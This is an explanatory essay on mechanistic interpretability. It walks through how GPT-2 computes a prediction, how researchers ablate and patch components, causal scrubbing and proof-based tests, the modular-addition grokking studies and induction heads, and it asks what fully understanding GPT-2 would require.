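# Whether humans will ever fully understand GPT-2

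## GPT-2 and what full understanding would require

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI built and released in 2019. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. According to OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, the company trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses. In November it released the largest model, with its code and weights.

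Anyone can download GPT-2's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and run the model at home. But nobody can fully explain how these numbers produce the model's predictions, because an automatic training procedure set them, not a person. The procedure adjusted them a little at a time for as long as the predictions kept improving. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what trained networks compute, and GPT-2 is among the models they have studied most.

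Lee and Trott (2023), in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, used GPT-2 to show general readers how hard it is to understand a language model. Their example was a 25-page paper by five researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, about how GPT-2 completes a single sentence. In it, Mary and John go to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model predicts "Mary", and the paper traced how it arrives at "Mary" rather than "John". The paper did not explain why GPT-2 predicts a name at all. If John had gone to a restaurant and given someone his keys, "the valet" would have been a better guess. Lee and Trott thought that fully explaining this one prediction might take further months or years, and that understanding large language models in general might take decades.

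### From a prompt to a prediction

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a web page that runs GPT-2 live and displays each step. One of its example prompts, "Data visualization empowers", is short enough to follow through GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models and the subject of most of the research.

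GPT-2 receives the three-word prompt as four tokens, the units in which it reads and writes: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, made by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. Common words get their own token, while rarer ones such as "empowers" are split into pieces.

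GPT-2 then looks up each token in a table that has one row of 768 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. It adds this row to a row from a second table, which has one row for each position in the text. The second table has 1,024 rows, so GPT-2 cannot process more than 1,024 tokens at once. The prompt is now four lists of 768 numbers. The list for "powers" doesn't yet contain any information about "em" or "visualization".

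These lists are the beginning of what researchers call the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each layer reads the lists and adds something to them twice, once through its attention heads and once through a block of neurons, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the outcome as a running sum:

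final list = starting list + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

This is very convenient for anyone who wants to take the model apart, since they can ask how much each piece added to the total. But before each component reads the stream, GPT-2 rescales the numbers by a factor that depends on the text. Barez and colleagues leave this factor out of the formula because it is nearly constant for a fixed prompt, though it varies between prompts.

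Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve of them. A head uses matrices fixed by training to turn the 768 numbers at each position into three lists of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update "powers", it compares the query there with the keys of all four tokens, multiplying the query and each key entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each sum by 8 (the square root of 64) and converts the four scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, turns the total back into 768 numbers and adds them to the stream at "powers". A token never receives information from later tokens.

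Lee and Trott compare this to matchmaking. In their invented example, the query at the word "his" is in effect a search for a noun describing a male person. The key at "John" marks it as such a noun, so the two match and information about John moves to "his". The analogy is helpful, but a real query is 64 unlabeled numbers, and much of the research is working out what they represent.

The MLP handles each position separately. In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers in the stream by its own 768 weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that brings strongly negative sums close to zero. The neuron then scales a second list of 768 numbers by this result and adds it to the stream. In symbols, the MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the list it reads, σ is the curve, and the other letters are weights.

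After the twelfth layer, GPT-2 compares the list at "powers" with every row of the token table. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

Researchers can watch a prediction form by converting the stream into scores before the last layer. Lee and Trott describe how researchers at Brown University did this with a 24-layer GPT-2. They gave the model Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. Up to layer 15, the highest-scoring candidate had no apparent connection to the question. In layers 16 to 19 it was "Poland", and from layer 20 it was "Warsaw". The researchers traced this change to the MLP in layer 20, which added a list of numbers that changes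 a country into its capital. Adding the same list to "China" produced "Beijing".

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, works in the same way with more of nearly everything.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | about 1.5 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 |
| Width (numbers per position in the stream) | 768 | 1,600 |
| Attention heads | 144 (12 per layer) | 1,200 (25 per layer) |
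| MLP neurons | 36,864 (3,072 per layer) | 307,200 (6,400 per layer) |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | 50,257 tokens |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

The layers, widths, vocabulary and input length come from Radford and colleagues, and the head counts come from the *Model Selection Guide*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers. The neuron counts are four times the width, a ratio taken from Modular's *Model configuration*. Older papers often list GPT-2 small as having 117 million parameters, a counting mistake that OpenAI later corrected. About 39 million of the actual 124 million parameters are in the two lookup tables, 28 million are in the attention heads and 57 million are in the MLPs.

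All of this is arithmetic that a person could do by hand. At one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleep, GPT-2 small would take about forty years per token. The person would then have the right probabilities without knowing why they were right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this situation with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the procedure that achieves it, and the physical or numerical means that carry the procedure out. For a neural network, people know the means exactly and can repeat or alter any step. The gap is in their knowledge of the procedure, which includes what properties of the text the network tracks and how it uses them.

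### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. The simplest method is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. When the Brown researchers disabled the MLP that changed the model's prediction from Poland to Warsaw, the model no longer predicted Warsaw.

"Removing" a component can mean setting its output to zero, replacing that output with its average over many texts, or replacing it with the component's output on another text picked at random. The choice affects the result. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for the random replacement. If a component has always produced numbers around 50, suddenly changing them to zeros may disrupt everything downstream, even if those numbers never carried any information about the text. An average is less disruptive, but it still removes the normal variation and may be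 a value that the component never produces. A random replacement resembles ordinary activity and lacks only the connection to the current text.

Activation patching is a more targeted use of the same operation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as questions asking for the capital of Poland and the capital of France, then copies one component's activity from the France run into the Poland run. If the answer shifts from Warsaw towards Paris, that component carried information about the country. Researchers can repeat this for each component to map where the information travels.

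Such work usually produces a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a part of the network's graph of computations whose components, and the connections that carry information between them, jointly produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers typically ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. The more closely the remaining parts match what the full model does, the more faithful the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds that the behaviour should be concentrated in the circuit and that the circuit should have no superfluous parts. Both conditions are needed because the whole of GPT-2 is a perfectly faithful but useless circuit for anything GPT-2 does.

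In practice, researchers define a behaviour by a set of prompts chosen to elicit it, and a circuit explains the model only on those prompts. They therefore make progress one behaviour at a time. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learned to find circuits in GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours and then found them for seven others without further training. This is faster than writing a 25-page paper on each, but nineteen behaviours are very few for a model of general web text, and nobody has a list of the rest.

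Even for a single behaviour, it is hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis. An experiment can show that an MLP retrieves a fact about Paris without showing whether that MLP is enough on its own or works with other components.

### What counts as an explanation

A circuit diagram shows where something happens, but whether it also explains anything depends on what one wants from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to define a mechanistic explanation. By their definition, it must be about the model itself, which for GPT-2 means the probabilities and not the text a program samples from them. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions. It must trace the causes step by step from input to output, so a correlation or a statement of purpose ("this head is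 for grammar") is not enough. It must also be possible to prove it wrong by experiment.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator get the same answer to 17 × 24, but long multiplication explains only how the child got it. Ablating everything outside a circuit mostly tests behavioural faithfulness, so a claim about the model's intermediate steps needs a test that examines those steps.

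Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, is an attempt to test precise hypotheses about what each part of a network computes. Suppose a small network takes in three numbers, and someone claims that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D reports whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and another part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. If the tester runs the network on 5, 6, 7 and then on 8, 0, 4, the first number is greater than 3 both times. Under the hypothesis, A's activity from one run should work just as well in the other, so the tester swaps it in. The tester may not swap B's activity between these runs, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activity can come from any run. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can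 at the same time, choosing at random among the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It then measures how much the network's performance drops. If the hypothesis is correct, performance should not drop at all.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence balance. The team already had an account of how it worked, which named three attention heads and what each one checks. They scored the account on a scale where 100% is the undisturbed network's performance and 0% is its performance when the right answers are shuffled. Two partial versions of the account scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. The score fell as the account became more specific because every additional claim permits more swaps. A hypothesis vague enough to permit hardly any swaps will pass easily, so the percentage means little unless the reader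 knows how much the hypothesis claimed.

An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. If two properties of a text always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component responds to. It can also fail to reveal that an explanation omits components that suppress others. A network may use a rule of thumb and have separate components that suppress the rule where it would mislead. On prompts where the rule works, those components only make the network's predictions worse, so an explanation that leaves them out will look better than it should.

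The researchers who developed causal scrubbing came to think less of the explanations they were testing with it. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, later called its measure by far the most reasonable one available, but said nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. The low scores helped persuade the team to leave interpretability a few months after publication. Another researcher replied to Shlegeris that causal scrubbing had since confirmed explanations of several tiny networks, including some that do modular arithmetic. Together, the two remarks suggest that the method has succeeded mainly on very small networks.

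### Standards for the whole model

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding networks but admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. Three standards recur in the discussion, and a model could meet one but fail the others.

By the most natural standard, a person understands GPT-2 if they can answer any question about it without handing the question to another system. Some questions would be local, such as why a certain neuron responds to "powers". Others would cover everything the model could do, such as whether any prompt makes it recite a given phone number. The number of possible full-length prompts for GPT-2 has more than 4,800 digits, so no one could answer these by trying every prompt. The person would need general rules that cover all cases, including the odd ones.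 A milder version of the standard allows unlimited time and notes. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who described both versions in a comment on Gao's essay, considers both unattainable.

Neither of Gao's own two proposals requires such a person. Both test whether explanations can replace the parts of the model they explain. The first, feature quality, concerns the properties that the model represents, called features. Researchers describe when a feature becomes active, use the description to simulate its activity, and replace the real values in the model with the simulated ones. If the descriptions are right, the model predicts as well as before. The second, circuit faithfulness, concerns whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao wants to test this with causal scrubbing or a successor to it, again without loss of performance.

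For GPT-2 small, this would mean descriptions precise enough to replace the activity of all 36,864 neurons, or of whatever better units researchers find, and an account of how the 144 attention heads pass the results between tokens. Choosing the units is also a problem. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits all 72 of the main weight matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, each of which would need its own description. According to the paper, even this division does not isolate every mechanism.

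The phrase "without loss of performance" is also stricter than it sounds. Radford and colleagues measured their models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5 and the largest, GPT-2 XL, had 17.5. If someone replaced the parts of GPT-2 XL with explanations and its perplexity rose to 37.5, the result would still write passable English, but it would have lost all the improvement that came from making the model twelve times larger. The subtler regularities behind that improvement are presumably the hardest to explain.

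Nobody is close to fully understanding GPT-2 yet. Gao wrote in December 2025 that on the strongest measures the field can think of, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero". Gao published no table of results with this remark and did not say which measures it covers, so it is best read as an insider's judgement. It fits Redwood's experience, in which scores fell as hypotheses became more exact. Gao sees the low scores as a reason to continue, because measures with so much room for improvement let the field tell when it is getting better. Meanwhile, researchers use weaker tests, such as replacing everything outside a circuit with averages. Gao also sees an incentive problem, since results reported under a stricter test will look no better than those in the previous paper.

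The remaining standard, which is closer to mathematics, requires a mechanistic estimate, a figure for how well the network performs that someone has deduced from its weights instead of measuring it on samples. A related idea, surprise accounting, penalizes an explanation for both its length and whatever it leaves unexplained. Radford and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on LAMBADA, a test that requires a long memory for context, and found that it correctly guesses the last word of a passage 46% of the time. To meet the standard, someone would have to get close to 46% by reasoning about the model's 124 million parameters. They would also need a usable description of the passages. Such a description is easy to give for a tiny network whose inputs are random numbers, but GPT-2 learned from about eight million web pages, and no formula describes what people write on web pages.

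The deduction, the simulated neurons and a person's answers could each be more or less exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, and by some chosen measure. A rough account is enough to steer GPT-2 away from a topic, but guaranteeing that it will never produce a certain sentence requires a very precise one. At the finest scale, an explanation would reproduce all the accidents of training along with whatever is worth knowing. On this view, "fully" has no meaning until someone specifies the precision and the purpose.

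Ayonrinde and Jaburi also name an assumption that the whole enterprise depends on, explanatory optimism, but they don't argue that it is true. The strong form says that people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak form says that they can understand most of what is important. The standards depend on this assumption to different degrees. No one could answer every question about GPT-2 unless something like the strong form were true. A mechanistic estimate may not require even the weak form, because a computer could search for the deduction and check it. Redwood Research intended from the start that causal scrubbing could be used this way, with one program finding explanations and another testing them, without anyone having to understand them.

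## How a one-layer transformer does modular addition

The trained transformer that researchers have come closest to fully explaining is far smaller than GPT-2 and has a single task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studies a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17. People add hours on a clock the same way, modulo 12.

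The network reads three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign) and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and roughly 227,000 parameters in total, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, and the network learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. The tokens were arbitrary symbols at the start, so the network had no built-in information about their order, such as that 51 comes after 50.

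### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found a method in the weights that places the numbers on a circle. Each number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At k = 1, the circle looks like a clock face with 113 hours. At k = 35, neighbouring numbers are far apart, separated by 35/113 of a full turn.

The table that converts tokens into lists of numbers supplies the coordinates of the two inputs, cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

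cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point at the angle w(a+b). The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. At k = 35, for example, 50 is at 175.2° and 80 is at 280.4°. Their sum is 455.6°, which is the same direction as 95.6°, the angle of 17.

Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c with a third identity:

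cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its weights. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

A wrong answer may score only slightly lower, though. At k = 1, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, and a small error elsewhere in the network could push it ahead of 17. At k = 35, 18 scores about −0.37, so this frequency separates the two easily. But every frequency has near-ties. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 25 scores nearly as high as 17. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on each.

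| Candidate answer to 50 + 80 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The table counts all frequencies equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each ended up with a different set of three or four frequencies, so there is nothing special about these five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler type of network, finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses.

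### The evidence from weights and ablations

The first clue was that patterns throughout the network repeated at regular intervals. A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and a list of 113 numbers has 56 such frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the token table, only six had noticeable strength, and the rest of the network used five of those.

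They found the same five key frequencies in the matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. It consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. What remained after subtracting these patterns was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each pattern corresponds to a particular combination of neurons, whose activity closely followed cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), as the identities require. Individually, 433 of the 512 neurons largely followed one frequency. Two of the attention heads multiplied information about the two numbers together, while the other two heads seemed only to amplify the signal.

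The team then ran ablations, removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When the team blocked the ten combinations of neurons that feed the output patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

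When they replaced the network's own scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. Leo Gao's standards call for this kind of replacement, and the explanation passes. But because the replacement does better than the original, it isn't an exact copy. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons fit the single-frequency description less well. The formula might not explain why the network is slightly less confident in one sum than in another.

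The explanation also showed why the network improved abruptly during training. It had memorized its training questions after about 1,400 passes through them, but it did badly on new questions until around pass 10,000, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They found that the rotation method had been growing steadily since pass 1,400, while performance on new questions looked flat. The abrupt improvement came when training, which penalized large weights, removed the memorized answers. Nanda told the podcast AXRP that he had tried hard to understand the finished network "and then what happened during training just fell out". Barez and colleagues consider grokking the most complete demonstration of this use of interpretability, but they point out that such measures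 of progress usually come from the finished network and so work only in retrospect.

The identities require products such as cos(wa) × cos(wb), but a neuron in this network cannot multiply two inputs. It outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right quantities were present in the neurons' combined activity, and that two of the heads did some multiplying, but they did not explain how the neurons did the rest. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the MLP was therefore still a black box, although its inputs and outputs were well described.

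### The clock and the pizza

Within months, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a surprising second method. The team trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which the team named the clock. In others, the team fixed the attention so that it always drew equally on both numbers, so the heads could no longer multiply. These networks learned to add just as well, but by a different method, which the team called the pizza.

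A pizza network averages the two points on the circle and works with the midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also make 4, lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the centre. So the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires no multiplication, only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

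The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor that shrinks to zero for opposite numbers:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The networks compensated for this by using several circles. With only one circle left, a pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three, it answered 91.4% correctly. Adding three more circles, arranged to cover the weak spots of the first three, raised its accuracy to 100%.

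Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how much of the ordinary attention Zhong and colleagues left in place. Many networks matched neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the team's strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The team left detailed analysis of the rest for later.

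More recent work disputes the distinction between clock and pizza networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares the signals entering the neurons of one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both networks show the filled disc of midpoints that was supposed to be unique to the pizza. The paper extends the analysis to many more networks and concludes that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". A companion paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that all these networks follow one general scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and only the right answer is in every set. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the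 logarithm of the modulus.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the distinction, and all its networks are clocks by one of Zhong and colleagues' measures. It also shows that the two are easy to confuse, since each formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores generated by the other. Nobody in this dispute denies that the numbers lie on circles or that the scores peak where cos(w(a+b−c)) does. The disagreement is about the steps in between, and it has continued for more than two years since a paper was published with the sentence "We fully reverse engineer the algorithm" in its abstract.

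### Proofs as a test

A good fit and successful ablations can leave such disagreements open, so a stricter test would help. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning explanations into proofs. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. This is stricter than causal scrubbing, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts at random.

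Running the network on every input proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes no understanding. So the proof should also be compact, which means it takes much less computation than trying every input. With a good explanation, a short proof can guarantee high accuracy, so there is no need to choose between a long proof and a weak guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer networks without an MLP that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that each network's single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy with about 34 million operations. Proofs that relied on the whole explanation needed only a few million operations, but the best of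 them guaranteed only about 70%.

The guarantees fell because of small irregularities in the weights that the explanation did not cover. These irregularities mostly cancel out, but researchers can't use that in a proof unless they can say why, and they suspect that often there is no short reason. In the worst case the errors grow with every component they pass through, which makes it harder to prove something similar about GPT-2's twelve layers.

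Yip and colleagues, several of whom had worked on these proofs, used the same approach to open up the MLP in pizza networks. They found that the neurons belonging to one frequency divide up the circle. Each neuron has its own preferred direction φ, and these directions are spread fairly evenly. In its effect on the scores, each neuron's angle is almost exactly double the angle in its input. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, and leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the total would be an integral with a known value:

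∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here φ runs once around the circle. This is how neurons that cannot multiply can produce the cosine that the method needs.

The team found that the real neurons deviated from the integral by 3% to 5%. Without trying every input, they could prove only that the error stayed below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. So the account is much more accurate than anyone can yet show by proof. It also explains why the scores of this supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better. Each neuron carries a weaker second frequency that helps when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

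The account held for many networks but not all. Of the 151 networks the team trained, 100 had the same main frequency at input and output in every neuron, and in those 100 the measured errors were under 10% for 82% of the frequencies. All of the networks had fixed attention, so there is still no equally detailed account of the MLP in the original 2023 network.

### Networks that combine shuffles

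Addition modulo 113 is a group operation. Another is combining two rearrangements of five objects by doing one after the other, which gives another rearrangement of the same objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and small networks can learn to combine them.

Two papers studied the same kind of network on this task and explained it differently. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, which generalizes the rotations used for addition. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argued instead that each neuron responds to a simple property of the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves a certain object to a certain place.

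Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described something real but missed how the neurons work together. They wrote a new explanation and tested it on 100 networks by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it would take to try every input. The second paper's explanation gave no guarantee for any network. The new explanation also gave none for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit it. Wu and colleagues say that they understand only about half the networks they trained.

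They also repeated the second paper's interventions on a network for which they knew that paper's account could not be true. The results still supported the account, so these experiments, like causal scrubbing, can favour a wrong explanation. The proofs, by contrast, can make a correct explanation look poor, because a weak guarantee may only mean that the proof's estimates were too pessimistic.

### Why the task was favourable

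Modular addition is a very convenient task to study because it follows one exact rule. Researchers knew the rule in advance, and it has no exceptions. They could look at the network's behaviour on every possible input, and when they found a pattern in the weights, they could check whether it helped to produce the right sum. The network also had no facts about the world to store, whereas GPT-2 had to learn which city is the capital of Poland and countless other things that do not follow from any rule.

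The rule also has a ready-made mathematical tool, the Fourier transform. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the full addition table looks like thousands of separate entries, but the transform reduces it to a few shared waves. The team could find the method because the transform made the weights simple. Nobody knows of a transform that does the same for English. Even with modular addition, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues stressed that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks.

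Small size was probably less important than these advantages, since researchers have struggled to explain a network with only 432 parameters from a collection called AlgZoo. Knowing the rule also does not guarantee that a network represents it in familiar terms. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for basic mathematical ideas inside networks trained on group operations. They found hints that the networks capture the fact that a + b equals b + a, but could not extract the idea of an identity element, which in addition is zero.

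Some of the findings may carry over to language models. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have observed similar wave patterns in large pretrained models doing arithmetic. But for most of what GPT-2 does, researchers would have to discover the rule as well as the mechanism, and there may be no compact rule.

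## Induction heads in attention-only transformers and in GPT-2

A network that predicts English may still use some simple procedures. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such procedures in language models without MLPs. They trained models with zero, one and two layers of attention heads. Their equations also leave out the rescaling before each layer.

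### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues simplified the calculation of queries, keys and values by multiplying each head's matrices together. If x₁ is the list of numbers at the current token and x₂ the list at an earlier one, the score that determines how much the head attends to the earlier token is

(W_Q x₁) · (W_K x₂) = x₁ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x₂

Only the product W_QᵀW_K, called the QK matrix, affects which tokens the head attends to. Similarly, the value passes through W_V and then W_O, so only their product W_O W_V, called the OV matrix, affects what the head copies from those tokens. Researchers can therefore study the two matrices separately. They can also record the attention weights on a text and hold them fixed. Everything else in an attention-only model is then multiplication and addition, and each earlier token contributes separately to the final scores.

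### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

A model with zero layers looks up the current token's list of numbers and converts it directly into scores for the next token. It has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn how often one token follows another, for example, how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

One layer of heads adds a second part to the sum:

scores = W_U W_E t₁ + Σ (attention weight) × W_U W_O W_V W_E t₂

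Here t₁ is the current token, t₂ is an earlier token, W_E is the lookup table and W_U is the matrix that produces the scores. The sum runs over all heads and all the tokens they can attend to. Each term connects an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can come between the earlier token and the other two. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind".

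The same head might also handle "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV matrix's effect doesn't depend on which token is attending, so the head also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team found many such errors in the weights. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a word made that word more likely to come next.

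Elhage and colleagues concluded that they fully understood these one-layer models in the way one understands a large database. No unknown algorithm is left, and a person can look up why the model favours "mind". But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's OV table has 2.5 billion entries, and nobody had a good way to summarize them.

### How two layers complete a repeated pattern

With two layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote into the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. The earlier head's output can change the later head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends, or its values, which determine what it copies. In the two-layer model they analysed, composition mainly served to form what they called induction heads, which complete the pattern A B … A with B.

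*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) has an example from GPT-2. If the whole prompt is "N", GPT-2 predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it is much more confident of "athan". The simplest mechanism for this has three steps:

1. At the first "athan", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds numbers to the stream that mean "the previous token was N".
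2. At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches this label. The key at "athan" contains the label, so the head attends to "athan".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "athan", which raises its score as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this because its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens. The two-layer mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. When Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with this mechanism, since the QK matrices matched identical tokens and the OV matrices copied them.

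The model was more complicated than it first appeared, because a software bug had hidden some of the composition. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Redwood Research found similar complications in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study of a two-layer attention-only model. The researchers started with the simple explanation and ended with hypotheses that were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

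### A sudden change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They could not read the mechanism from the larger models' weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and raise the model's score for that token coming next.

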